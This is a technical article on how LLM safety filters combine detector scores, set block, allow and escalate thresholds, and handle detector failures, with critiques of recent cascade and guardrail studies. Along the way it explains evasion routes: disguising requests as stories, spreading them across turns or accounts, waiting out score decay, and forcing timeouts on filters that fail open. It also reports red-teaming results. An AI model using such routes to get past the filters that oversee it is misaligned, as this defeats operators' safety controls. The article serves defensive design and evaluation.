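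Referring a request for review when the detectors disagree uses information that an average discards. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but in the second case one detector may have caught something that another missed. The published pseudocode checks the threshold first, so a request above the threshold gets no review, however much the detectors disagree.

Hasan and colleagues report 99.98% accuracy on their main benchmark, with one miss among 24,145 harmful prompts and seven false positives, but there are reasons to doubt these figures. They describe a second dataset both as training material and as reserved for testing. They also report 99.94% accuracy on a set of 100 prompts, where a single mistake would lower accuracy to 99%. And if the main benchmark has 28,000 prompts, as its name implies, their 15% test portion would hold about 4,200, not 24,145.

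Even if the figures are correct, they don't show that combining the scores helps. Hasan and colleagues compare the combined system with the general language model alone, which reached 88.76% accuracy, but not with the trained classifier alone, which may account for most of the result. They also don't give the weights or compare results with and without referral on disagreement. They tested on benchmarks, not on live traffic or against an attacker who adapted to the system.

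*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) combines scores across several versions of the same request. Attackers often wrap a harmful request in a story or a claim about research, so SRD-GUARD has a language model write five more direct versions. Four small models then score the original and each rewrite from 0 to 10. The system averages the four scores for each version and blocks the request if any version reaches 6. If every version is below 3, the original goes to the main model unchanged. In the remaining cases, if the rewrites score higher on average than the original, the system sends the riskiest rewrite to the main model with a warning. Otherwise it sends the original with a warning.

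Wang and colleagues tested this on 300 harmful prompts, each disguised by three attack methods, and 300 harmless prompts on sensitive topics. With a main model that has little safety training, the system prevented harmful answers in 91%, 85% and 98% of cases for the three attacks and refused 8% of the harmless prompts. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the main model, it stopped every attack and refused 12% of the harmless prompts. These success rates include attacks that the filter let through but the main model refused.

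The rewrites made the largest difference. Without them, average success on the less protected model fell from 91% to 51%, while the refusal rate barely changed. Averaging helped too. With one scorer instead of four, the system refused 37% of the harmless prompts.

Adding a fifth scorer made the results worse. On one attack, the defense's success rate fell from 85% to 66%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 8% to 32%. A scorer that was only too strict or too lenient would have reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Since both increased, the fifth scorer probably ranked the prompts badly. A learned combiner could have given it almost no weight, but an equal average weights every scorer the same. Wang and colleagues don't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing the number of scorers or rewrites, so these settings may be partly fitted to the test prompts.

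They tested neither live traffic nor an attacker who knew about the rewriting, and they don't report how much computation the method adds. With six versions and four scorers, the system must compute 24 scores for every request as well as generate the rewrites. Rewriting might also remove the facts that show a request is legitimate. The rewriting model is instructed to keep essential context, but if it changed the administrator's "our office network" to "a network", the request would look more suspicious than it was.

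### Combining scores within a response

Some detectors score a response token by token while the model is writing it. If the filter uses the highest token score, one abnormally high score can block a harmless answer. Suppose 1 harmless token in 100,000 gets a very high score by chance. An answer of 1,000 tokens then has about a 1% chance of being blocked by mistake, for the same reason that five detectors produce more false positives than one.

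Smoothing reduces this problem by averaging each new score with earlier ones:

smoothed score = α × new score + (1 − α) × previous smoothed score

With α = 0.1, a single token that scores 1 among tokens that score 0 raises the smoothed score to only 0.1. But a harmful passage in which every token scores 1 takes 16 tokens to reach a threshold of 0.8, and the user may already have read them. With α = 0.5, the same passage reaches the threshold in three tokens, but a single token that scores 1 among zeros raises the smoothed score to 0.5.

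Smoothing can't turn a run of moderate scores into a high one. If every token in a long answer scores 0.7, the smoothed score never rises above 0.7.

### Accumulating risk over a conversation

A user can also spread a harmful request over several turns, none of which looks serious alone. Stateful detection can account for this by judging each request together with earlier ones from the same conversation, but a user with several accounts can still split the request across them.

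*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows that averaging also fails when combining scores across a conversation. If every turn scores 0.5, any weighted average is 0.5, whether the conversation has two turns or 20. Its method instead takes the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that contain suspicious wording. It adds more points for patterns such as steadily rising scores, and blocks the conversation if the total reaches 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 and contain suspicious wording total 0.95, while one such turn among four totals 0.61.

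The method caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations, nearly all assembled from existing attack prompts, and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. Corll considers its precision of 81.5% good enough for production, but that figure depends on attacks making up more than 5% of the test conversations. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were an attack, precision would be about 0.75%. The method also caught none of the attacks in two other datasets, where the users avoided suspicious wording. Because it uses the share of suspicious turns, ten suspicious turns among 40 can score the same as one among four.

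A running total directly reflects repeated suspicion, but it needs a way to fall after normal turns. One method is decay, which multiplies the old total by a number below 1 before adding the new turn's score. With a multiplier of 0.8, turns that score 0.3 produce totals of 0.30, 0.54, 0.73 and 0.89, passing a threshold of 0.8 on the fourth turn. A single score of 0.3 shrinks to 0.03 after ten turns that score 0. Another method, CUSUM, adds each new score, subtracts the score of a normal turn, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. If the normal score is 0.1, turns that score 0.05 never raise the total, however long the conversation is.

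*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) presents Conversational Risk Accumulation, a framework that tracks how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether the model is refusing less often. It combines the three signals in a weighted sum, with default weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20.

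The paper's rising risk curves come from 30-turn examples that the researchers constructed by hand and say are not experimental results. Even in these examples, the sum reaches the suggested warning level of 0.45 for only one of the two attacks. For the other, which gradually wears down the model's refusals, it peaks at 0.17.

The weighted sum did poorly on labeled sessions. The main test used 1,200 sessions generated from templates, half of them attacks and half harmless sessions on matching topics. A randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless session only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold that caught 90% of the attacks in a separate validation set flagged two thirds of the harmless sessions.

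A small neural network trained to combine the signals, reading them turn by turn, raised the result from 60% to 99%. The result fell to 83% after a language model reworded the templates, so the network had partly learned the original wording. The researchers also left each of the three attack types out of the training data in turn and tested the network on the missing type. The result was 100% for wearing down refusals, 45% for splitting up a prohibited request, and 0% for gathering facts about a person, where every harmless session scored higher than every attack.

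Mishra and colleagues also tested the network on 750 attacks written by people and 222 real chats, all three turns long. A random attack scored higher than a random harmless chat 92% of the time, but at the threshold carried over from the generated sessions, the network caught only 20.7% of the attacks. For a later version, they report that a threshold of 0.492 caught every generated attack with no false positives among the 1,000 harmless chats used to set it. They also report that a lower threshold, 0.476, caught only 90% of the attacks. Raising a threshold can't catch more attacks, so these two results can't describe the same model on the same sessions.

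Another test of the weighted sum shows how a running score can penalize users for harmless changes of topic. When Mishra and colleagues compared human-written attacks with ordinary chats of the same length, an attack outscored a chat only 8% of the time. The ordinary users changed the subject more, and the framework counts distance from the opening topic as risk. The administrator might ask about a birthday cake, then a tax form, then the office network, and the score would rise because the later topics are unrelated to the first.

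The measure of disclosed information has a related problem, because without decay it never falls. Mishra and colleagues recommend decay for long sessions but didn't test it. They also describe ways an attacker might evade the scores, but don't report how the framework performed against them. Faster decay is fairer to the administrator but makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection by waiting between steps. Keeping a separate total for each kind of harm would help, since a question about medicines in the morning would then not raise a cyber-abuse score in the afternoon.

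Decay doesn't revise the score of an earlier turn when a later one explains it. If the administrator pastes in a signed testing contract after three suspicious questions, those questions should immediately count for less, but a simple running total keeps their scores. A guard model that rereads the whole conversation can take the contract into account. In the test on human-written attacks, Qwen3Guard, which rereads the conversation this way, ranked attacks above harmless chats 99.7% of the time, compared with 70% for Llama Guard 3. Rereading takes more compute as the conversation grows, so an operator might use the running total only to decide when to reread.

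## Choosing between allowing, blocking and escalating

Nothing so far justifies the example policy's thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8. An operator can derive better ones by weighing how serious each possible mistake would be.

### Thresholds from costs

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. It is a mistake to allow a harmful request or to block a harmless one. Suppose for now that a reviewer always reaches the right answer, so the only downside of escalating is the review itself.

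| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | p × C_miss |
| Block | (1 − p) × C_false |
| Escalate | C_review |

The policy should take the cheapest action. Review costs less than allowing if p is above C_review / C_miss, and less than blocking if p is below 1 − C_review / C_false. The review band is therefore:

C_review / C_miss < p < 1 − C_review / C_false

Suppose that a miss costs 1,000, a wrongly blocked request costs 10 and a review costs 1. The band then runs from 0.001 to 0.9. If no review is available, there is a single threshold, at the point where allowing and blocking cost the same:

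p = C_false / (C_miss + C_false) = 10 / 1,010 ≈ 0.0099

The policy should then block any request that is more than about 1% likely to be harmful, even though 99 in 100 requests near that threshold are harmless. At the threshold, allowing and blocking each have an expected cost of 9.9, so a review that costs more than that is never worthwhile.

These thresholds apply to probabilities, not to raw scores. If the network administrator's 0.62 is a true probability, the expected loss is 620 for allowing the request, 3.8 for blocking it and 1 for reviewing it, so the policy should escalate. But if the detector was calibrated on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, correcting for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 lowers the probability to about 0.00016. The expected loss from allowing the request is then 0.16, so the policy should allow it.

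The rule is a version of the reject option, which C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and developed further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). When no character is probable enough, the machine can reject the input, at a fixed penalty, and leave it to a person. In the basic version, all mistakes carry the same penalty. If a mistake has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of 0.1, a machine choosing between two characters should reject whenever its probability for the more likely one is below 0.9. If the penalty for a rejection is 0.5 or more, the machine should always choose the more likely character. Filters need different penalties for different mistakes, which is why the band in the example extends much further above the single threshold than below it.

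### Reviewers who are wrong, slow or busy

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer lets through a share m of the harmful requests and blocks a share f of the harmless ones, escalation costs:

C_review + p × m × C_miss + (1 − p) × f × C_false

With the same three costs as before, the band changes as follows.

| Harmful requests the reviewer lets through | Harmless requests the reviewer blocks | Review band |
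|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.001 to 0.9 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0015 to 0.44 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.0017 to 0.078 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.0030 to 0.017 |

Reviewer errors barely move the lower end of the escalation band, but they sharply reduce the upper end. For a request that is 62% likely to be harmful, the expected loss is 3.8 if it is blocked and about 63 if it goes to a reviewer who misses one attack in ten. The operator should measure reviewers' error rates on requests from the band, because it contains the hard cases.

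The formula also treats the reviewer as equally reliable on every request with the same score, but a reviewer may be good at judging medical questions and poor at judging code. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* points to methods that learn from the request itself which cases to escalate, but they need more training.

If waiting for review adds a loss of 4 for each harmless user and the reviewer makes no mistakes, the escalation band shrinks to between 0.005 and 0.83. If waiting is as bad for them as a refusal, escalation is always worse than blocking. A human verdict that arrives the next day is close to a refusal for someone in the middle of a chat.

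Automated checks are faster, but their delays add up when they run in sequence. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) recommends running independent checks at the same time. Three checks that take 100, 150 and 300 milliseconds then take 300 in total instead of 550. A cascade saves work by running the second detector only when the first one's score makes it necessary, so running both at once loses that saving. For answers that appear word by word, the gateway software Hadrian can check the text in batches or once the answer is complete. Checking at the end adds the least delay, but the user may already have read harmful text by then.

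Reviewers also have limited time. In the worked example from the first section, reviewing every flag would take 46 people. If there are too few reviewers, the operator should send them the requests for which a review saves the most, which are not the ones with the highest scores. At p = 0.01, a perfect review costs 1 and avoids an expected cost of 9.9, a saving of 8.9. At 0.62 it saves 2.8, and at 0.85 only 0.5. If the queue started with the riskiest requests, reviewers would therefore spend their time on cases that the policy could block at little cost. The operator can instead raise the assumed cost of a review until demand matches capacity. At a cost of 5, the band runs from 0.005 to 0.5. A high-scoring request may still be worth reviewing for another reason, such as deciding whether to suspend the account.

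### Harms too large to price

The calculation becomes unreliable when a miss could be catastrophic. Raising the loss assigned to a miss from 1,000 to 1 million lowers the single threshold from 0.0099 to 0.00001. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, the average request exceeds that threshold, so the policy would block any request that the detector didn't score as unusually safe. With a loss of 1 billion, the threshold is 1 in 100 million. Nobody has the evidence to settle which figure is right for a biological attack, and no test set is large enough to check probabilities that small.

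Perfect review would solve part of the problem, since the upper end of its band doesn't depend on the cost of a miss. But the reviewer in the second row of the table, who misses 1% of attacks, is no longer good enough, because raising the cost of a miss to 1 million lowers the upper end of that reviewer's band from 0.44 to 0.00085.

An operator can fix a limit for one kind of error and then reduce the other as far as possible, which avoids having to put a number on how bad each error is. Cunningham and colleagues did this for Anthropic's filter against weapons misuse. In their two-stage test, they set the final classifier's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They set the first classifier's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of the attacks collected in internal tests. Statistical methods can guarantee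 some limits of this kind under stated assumptions.

A limit still implies how much worse a miss is than a false positive, and the operator can calculate that ratio. A policy that blocks at probability t treats a miss as (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false positive, so the ratio is 99 at t = 0.01. If a policy blocked requests about biological weapons only at t = 0.5, the ratio would be 1, and helping an attacker would count as no worse than refusing a student.

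### Anthropic's cascade

In a cascade, the reviewer is usually another model, which makes review far cheaper. If using a second detector adds a loss of 0.001 on the same scale and that detector makes no mistakes, the escalation band runs from 0.000001 to 0.9999. The first detector would then almost never need to block a request by itself. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026) follows this pattern, since its first stage can only let an exchange pass or escalate it.

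In the first version, both stages were language models that judged the request and response together while the protected model was still writing. The first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second, but it checked all traffic and escalated about 10%, so it accounted for roughly 77% of the total cost. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than a single classifier that checked every exchange. The updated second-stage classifier alone cut the cost by a factor of 3, so the two-stage design contributed a further factor of about 1.8.

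The next version replaced the compute-heavy first stage with a probe, which reuses activations that the protected model computes anyway. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a language model also scores the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the language model at 0.45. During a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so about 1 in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a flag.

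| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Traffic flagged | High-risk weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Single classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe and language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The cost savings are large and clear. The reduction in false positives is smaller than the comparison with 0.38% suggests, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous-generation design flagged only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems had slightly lower flag rates than the final one.

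The last column comes from red-teaming, in which Anthropic invited people to attack the system. They looked for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. A weakness counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts against the final system, they found one high-risk weakness, after 30 hours of work, and it did not produce answers to all eight questions.

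One discovery is too few to show that the final system is stronger than the version with two language models. If both were equally weak, testers would still have found at most one weakness in the final system about 48% of the time. Even at the last generation's rate of discovery, the chance would be about 12%. The results are consistent with the final system being much cheaper to run and not noticeably weaker, but they don't rule out a successful attack. Expert testers outside the bounty program found methods that worked across the prohibited questions against the version with two language models, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

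### Google DeepMind's cascade

The cascade that Google DeepMind tested on cyber misuse (January 2026) also starts with a probe, but here the probe can block a request without a second opinion. With probe score s and two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if s ≤ τ₁, allow
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, follow the language model's verdict
- if s ≥ τ₂, block

The researchers set the thresholds by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. The weights apply to rates, not to individual mistakes, so they don't necessarily put convenience above safety. If 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack, one percentage point of false positives affects about 10,000 times as many requests as one percentage point of misses. With weights of 50 and 5, a single miss would then count about 1,000 times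 as much as a single false positive.

The researchers first tried a band of equal width on either side of the probe's own threshold. They then set the two ends separately, which fits the cost rule better because that rule doesn't require a symmetrical band. Their procedure starts by sending every request to the language model. It then moves requests back to the probe from the bottom or the top of the scale, each time choosing the end that adds less error per call avoided.

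On its own, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. These figures are averages, and errors differed greatly between types of request.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
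| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known evasion methods missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe and the language model fail on different requests, so the best cascade of the two had a lower error than either one alone. Widening that cascade's band increased the error, because the language model then overrode the probe on requests that the probe classified more accurately.

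The share of requests that the best cascade sent to the language model is unclear. A chart shows 8%, but an appendix lists about 3% for the same setting. The researchers also report that a cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean 2% of requests if every request cost the same. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers used the test results to find the best point on the cost curve. The evidence for the savings is therefore better than the evidence for higher accuracy.

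The researchers admit that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter. The cascade can correct the probe only when the probe's score falls inside the band. If the probe confidently scores a disguised attack as harmless, the language model never receives it.

### Why position can matter more than quality

Anthropic's second stage releases about 99% of what it receives, so it usually determines the outcome. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined a cascade where the second opinion almost never determines the outcome. Their research group built the system, BARBICAN, which checks for prompt injections before an AI agent uses an outside tool. BARBICAN first applies text-matching rules and compares the prompt with known attacks. Prompts that fall between two thresholds go to a small neural classifier, the arbitrator.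 BARBICAN blocks these prompts unless a rule releases them.

Half of the 25,000 test prompts were malicious. The review band received 7,453 prompts, of which 96.8% were attacks. To measure the arbitrator's influence, the researchers replaced all its verdicts with "malicious" and then with "benign", leaving everything else unchanged. The first replacement changed 12 decisions, all for the better, and the second changed 140, all for the worse. The arbitrator's verdict could therefore affect at most 152 decisions, all on attacks, so even a perfect arbitrator could only have matched a rule that blocks the whole band.

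This limit has two causes. The earlier layers had left only 237 harmless prompts in the band, so there was little for the arbitrator to correct. BARBICAN's release rules then blocked all 237 regardless of the arbitrator's output. When the researchers installed a much better classifier, Prompt Guard 2, it classified 202 harmless prompts as benign, but BARBICAN still blocked them all. The replacement changed 16 decisions in total. The same classifier changed 1,015 decisions, 577 of them for the better, when used in the earlier layer that compares prompts with known attacks. It had more influence there because that layer's scores help determine which prompts reach the band.

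Improving the arbitrator made the system slightly worse. The researchers fixed a fault in how the arbitrator read text. It had ranked prompts worse than chance, and the fix made it a useful classifier, but BARBICAN's recall fell from 80.7% to 80.3%. This happened because the repaired arbitrator gave more benign verdicts, and those verdicts could release only attacks.

Switching the arbitrator off would have been a misleading test of its influence, because the result depends on how BARBICAN then handles the band's prompts. It changed 674 decisions if BARBICAN treated those prompts as allowed, 135 if it left them unresolved, and 12 if it used its normal procedure for an unavailable arbitrator. Replacing the arbitrator's output with each of the two constant verdicts is a better check. If neither replacement changes the results much, the arbitrator has little influence, however accurate it is.

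The high share of attacks in the band partly reflects the test set. The band contained 58% of the attacks and 1.9% of the harmless prompts. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the same band would be about 99.7% harmless. A good arbitrator would then have many harmless prompts to release, but the release rules would still hinder it. On a separate set of prompts, where 44% of the band were attacks, Prompt Guard 2 correctly cleared 114 harmless prompts and BARBICAN released none. The researchers found a similar arrangement in the code of SafeHarness, another defense. There, a text-matching rule flags an input, and the language model that judges it next can't remove the flag.

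The quality of the second stage matters when its verdicts affect the outcome and the escalated band contains both attacks and benign requests. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated a cascade of public classifiers in which 48% of the band were attacks and a benign verdict could release more than half of it. The arbitrator made 519 more correct decisions than always answering "attack" or always answering "benign", whichever was right more often. When they moved the band so that at least 97% of its 3,000 prompts were attacks, no arbitrator could have gained more than 80 correct decisions. With a threshold set for all traffic, two otherwise good classifiers lost several hundred correct decisions under the most permissive release rule. A second stage therefore needs a threshold set for the requests it receives.

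### Actions between allowing and blocking

Other actions fit the same calculation if the operator can estimate how much they reduce each cost. Suppose a fallback model can do only 1% of the harm of the main model, and its answer costs a harmless user 2, compared with 10 for a refusal. Fallback then costs 10p + 2(1 − p). If no reviewer is available, it is the lowest-cost action when p is between about 0.002 and 0.44. This depends on the weaker model being less dangerous in the category concerned, as Anthropic assumes when it routes flagged Claude Fable 5 requests to an older model.

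Redaction works when the harmful part of a request can be separated from the rest, such as a card number in a customer's question. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, the documentation for a detector used with its gateway, describes forwarding the cleaned text instead of blocking the request. API7's monitor mode leaves traffic unchanged and records whether the gateway would have blocked it, masked it or failed to apply the mask. Redaction can't help with the administrator's request, because the possible harm lies in the task itself.

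Asking for clarification helps if an honest user has been vague. The assistant could ask which systems the administrator wants to test and who authorized the work. The answer can improve the response, but it is weak evidence of honesty because an attacker can easily lie. If 95% of legitimate users and 80% of attackers would claim to have permission, the claim lowers the probability of harm only from 0.62 to 0.58.

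An identity check is stronger evidence because it is harder to fake. Suppose that 20% of legitimate users who send such requests have passed the check, but only 0.1% of attackers have. A verified account then divides the odds of harm by 200, and the probability falls from 0.62 to about 0.008. That is just below the single threshold of 0.0099, so a policy without review would allow the request. Not having passed the check is only weak evidence of harm, since 80% of the legitimate users haven't passed it either. The check also takes time (days in Helton's case), and an attacker can get around it with a stolen account.

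### When a detector fails

A filter that allows requests when its detector crashes or takes too long fails open, and one that blocks them fails closed.

When a request has no score, the best available estimate of p is the base rate. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the expected cost is 0.1 for allowing and 10 for blocking, so the example costs favor failing open. This assumes that scoring failures are unrelated to a request's content. If attackers can cause failures, attacks will make up a larger share of unscored requests, and failing closed has the lower expected cost once that share exceeds about 1%. Failing closed also has the lower expected cost at the base rate if a miss costs 1 million.

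Acteon's *LLM Guardrails* documents a gateway that checks automated actions and originally failed open, meaning it let an action through when the detector failed. The gateway now blocks the action, partly because an attacker who can force timeouts would otherwise get past the check. Acteon still suggests failing open for an advisory check on internal work that must not stall. It also recommends treating detector errors as the main alarm. During such an attack on a filter that fails open, the share of blocked actions stays flat or falls, so an operator watching only that figure would miss the attack.

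Other products have different defaults. Fiddler, a monitoring company, has a filter that by default blocks requests when its service is unreachable but allows them when an internal check doesn't finish. Each case has its own setting, so an operator who looked only at the first would wrongly conclude that the filter always blocks. LangWatch, another gateway, returns an error message in place of any model response it can't check. Mend's *error handling* describes a software library that by default lets the request continue after an error and records the failed check in its results, so the application's developer has to look for it there.

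| Product | Default when the check fails |
|---|---|
| Acteon | Block |
| Fiddler, service unreachable | Block |
| Fiddler, internal check fails | Allow |
| LangWatch, checks on responses | Block |
| LiteLLM with Vigil Guard, service unreachable | Block |
| Mend | Allow |

Microsoft likewise tells developers to confirm that the result from its *content filter* contains no error. TrueFoundry, which also sells a gateway, advises customers to begin by only logging violations, then to block violations but let requests through when the check fails. It recommends blocking in both cases only for customers who need strict compliance. This order limits disruption, but during the middle stage, anyone who can make the check fail can get a prohibited request through.

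Failures are also most likely when traffic is heaviest. According to tianpan.co, operators often give guard models only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so the guard models overload first. The failure setting may then apply to much of the traffic at once, and the operator may not know whether an attack or ordinary heavy use caused the overload.

Fallback is useful in this situation because its expected loss depends less on how many unscored requests are harmful. With the figures used earlier, sending every unscored request to the weaker model gives an expected loss of about 2 per request at the ordinary base rate. If one unscored request in ten is harmful, the expected loss is 2.8, compared with 9 for failing closed and 100 for failing open.

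## Setting thresholds before deployment

The cost rule gives a threshold on the probability of harm, but few detectors output a probability that an operator can trust. Most operators therefore run the detector on labeled requests, count the errors at each possible cut-off on the raw score, and pick a cut-off. The right one depends on what they want from the filter.

### Four targets

An operator can choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss or the one with the highest F1. A third option is to set a limit on false positives and catch as many harmful requests as possible within it. A fourth is to require a certified bound, which is a statistical guarantee that an error rate on future requests will stay below a chosen level.

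The first three can give different results even in a small invented example. The earlier application receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. As before, a miss costs 1,000 and a wrongly blocked request costs 10.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Expected cost a day | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 950 | 499,950 (5%) | 5,049,500 | 0.004 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 99,990 (1%) | 1,099,900 | 0.018 |
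| 0.8 | 800 | 19,998 (0.2%) | 399,980 | 0.073 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 5,000 (0.05%) | 450,000 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 500 (0.005%) | 705,000 | 0.33 |

The expected cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.8. If the operator allows at most 0.1% false positives, the best threshold is 0.9. F1 is highest at 0.99, where the filter misses 700 of the 1,000 harmful requests.

The cost result agrees with the earlier rule of blocking any request that is more than about 1% likely to be harmful. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 flags 200 more harmful requests and about 15,000 more harmless ones, so 1.3% of the added flags are correct. Lowering it again to 0.7 adds 100 harmful requests and about 80,000 harmless ones, and only 0.12% of those flags are correct.

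Statisticians call the budget method the Neyman–Pearson approach. Anthropic's 0.1% limit on WildChat is an example, while Google DeepMind's weighted error is closer to an expected cost. With the Neyman–Pearson approach, the operator doesn't need to know the base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with two overlapping groups of scores. When one group became twice as common as the other, the cut-off with the fewest total errors moved, and it misclassified 25.7% of the rarer group. The Neyman–Pearson cut-off didn't move, and it misclassified 5% of that group.

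A budget can also be too strict. In the table, an operator who keeps to a 0.1% budget gives up 200 catches a day that the stated costs would justify.

### Why F1 misleads when harm is rare

F1 depends on three counts:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + misses)

The formula gives a false positive and a miss the same weight. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if scores are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. The best F1 in the table is 0.33, so an operator who maximizes F1 flags only requests that are more than about 17% likely to be harmful. That treats a miss as five times as bad as a false positive, although this operator considers it 100 times as bad.

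Choosing the threshold by F1 on a balanced benchmark leads to the opposite error. If the operator tests the same detector on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, F1 is 0.95 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.94 at 0.7, 0.89 at 0.8, 0.75 at 0.9 and 0.46 at 0.99. The operator would therefore choose 0.5, which in the real application flags half a million harmless requests a day, and only about 1 in 530 flags is correct. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would lower the benchmark F1 by only 0.01 and flag 400,000 fewer harmless requests a day. By the same reasoning as before, choosing 0.5 treats a miss as about 11,000 times as bad as a false positive.

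Lipton and colleagues also found that flagging everything maximizes F1 when a detector's scores carry no information. This gives an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced benchmark, which looks respectable, but only 0.0002 in the example application.

Some researchers instead use the Youden index, which adds the share of harmful requests caught to the share of harmless requests allowed. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its two thresholds this way. The index doesn't change with the base rate, but it gives a percentage point of false positives the same weight as a percentage point of misses. In the example, the index is also highest at 0.5.

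The other threshold in *Beyond Red-Teaming* is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the filter misses none of them. This threshold depends heavily on one example. If somebody has mislabeled a harmless request and it scores 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.02.

### Risk control, step by step

If an operator sets the threshold so that the error rate on the test data exactly equals the limit, the true error rate will exceed the limit about half the time, because a test sample is as likely to be a little too easy as a little too hard. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets with a limit of 5% in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, and the true error rate was above 5% in about half of them.

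Risk control adds a margin that depends on the size of the sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general version, which for a filter works as follows:

1. Hold out labeled requests that nobody used to train the detector or adjust its instructions.
2. Sweep the threshold across a list of candidates and count the errors at each one.
3. Test each candidate against the assumption that its true error rate is above the limit.
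4. Among the candidates that pass, keep the most permissive, meaning the one that allows the most harmless requests.

Suppose an operator wants the detector from the table to miss at most 10% of harmful requests, and has 500 harmful requests to test it on. For each threshold, the operator calculates a p-value, which is the probability of getting at most the observed number of misses if the true miss rate were 10%. The threshold passes if its p-value is 0.05 or less.

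| Threshold | Misses out of 500 | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 (5.0%) | below 0.001 | Pass |
| 0.55 | 30 (6.0%) | 0.001 | Pass |
| 0.60 | 36 (7.2%) | 0.02 | Pass |
| 0.65 | 44 (8.8%) | 0.21 | Fail |
| 0.70 | 50 (10.0%) | 0.54 | Fail |

The operator should choose a threshold of 0.60. At 0.65, the filter missed fewer than 10% of the sample, but a filter with a true miss rate of 10% would do that well by chance about one time in five.

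Each candidate tested is another chance for one to pass by luck. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 by the number of candidates. With five candidates, each would need a p-value of 0.01 or less, and the operator would have to settle for a threshold of 0.55. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that testing in a fixed order usually does better. The operator starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure. This procedure needs no correction as long as the operator chose the order before looking at the data.

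The guarantee is:

P(true error rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here α is the limit on the error rate (10% in the example) and δ is the accepted chance that the procedure fails (5%). The probability is over random draws of the held-out sample. If many operators followed the procedure with separate samples, no more than about 5% would get a filter that misses over 10% of harmful requests.

The guarantee covers the average over all harmful requests, so the filter could still miss every attack of one rare type. It also assumes that future requests are drawn independently from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Attackers have a strong incentive to break that assumption. Ordinary traffic also drifts away from that distribution, and researchers have developed other guarantees for this drift.

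A weaker guarantee holds only on average over possible samples. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare the two kinds. For n held-out examples, the average version requires

(number of errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

At 0.65, the example gives 45/501, or 9.0%, so this test accepts the threshold that the stronger test rejected. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stronger test when a single violation would be serious and the operator has enough labeled data.

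In tests on Llama Guard's scores for conversations in which people had tried to make a language model misbehave, both monitors kept false alarms within the limits but caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations. A false alarm at any turn counted against the whole conversation, which matches what a user experiences when a filter ends a chat. On the other dataset, with a detector trained for it, the monitors caught nearly all the unsafe conversations. Risk control can limit the rate of one type of error for any detector, but a worse detector will then make more errors of the other type.

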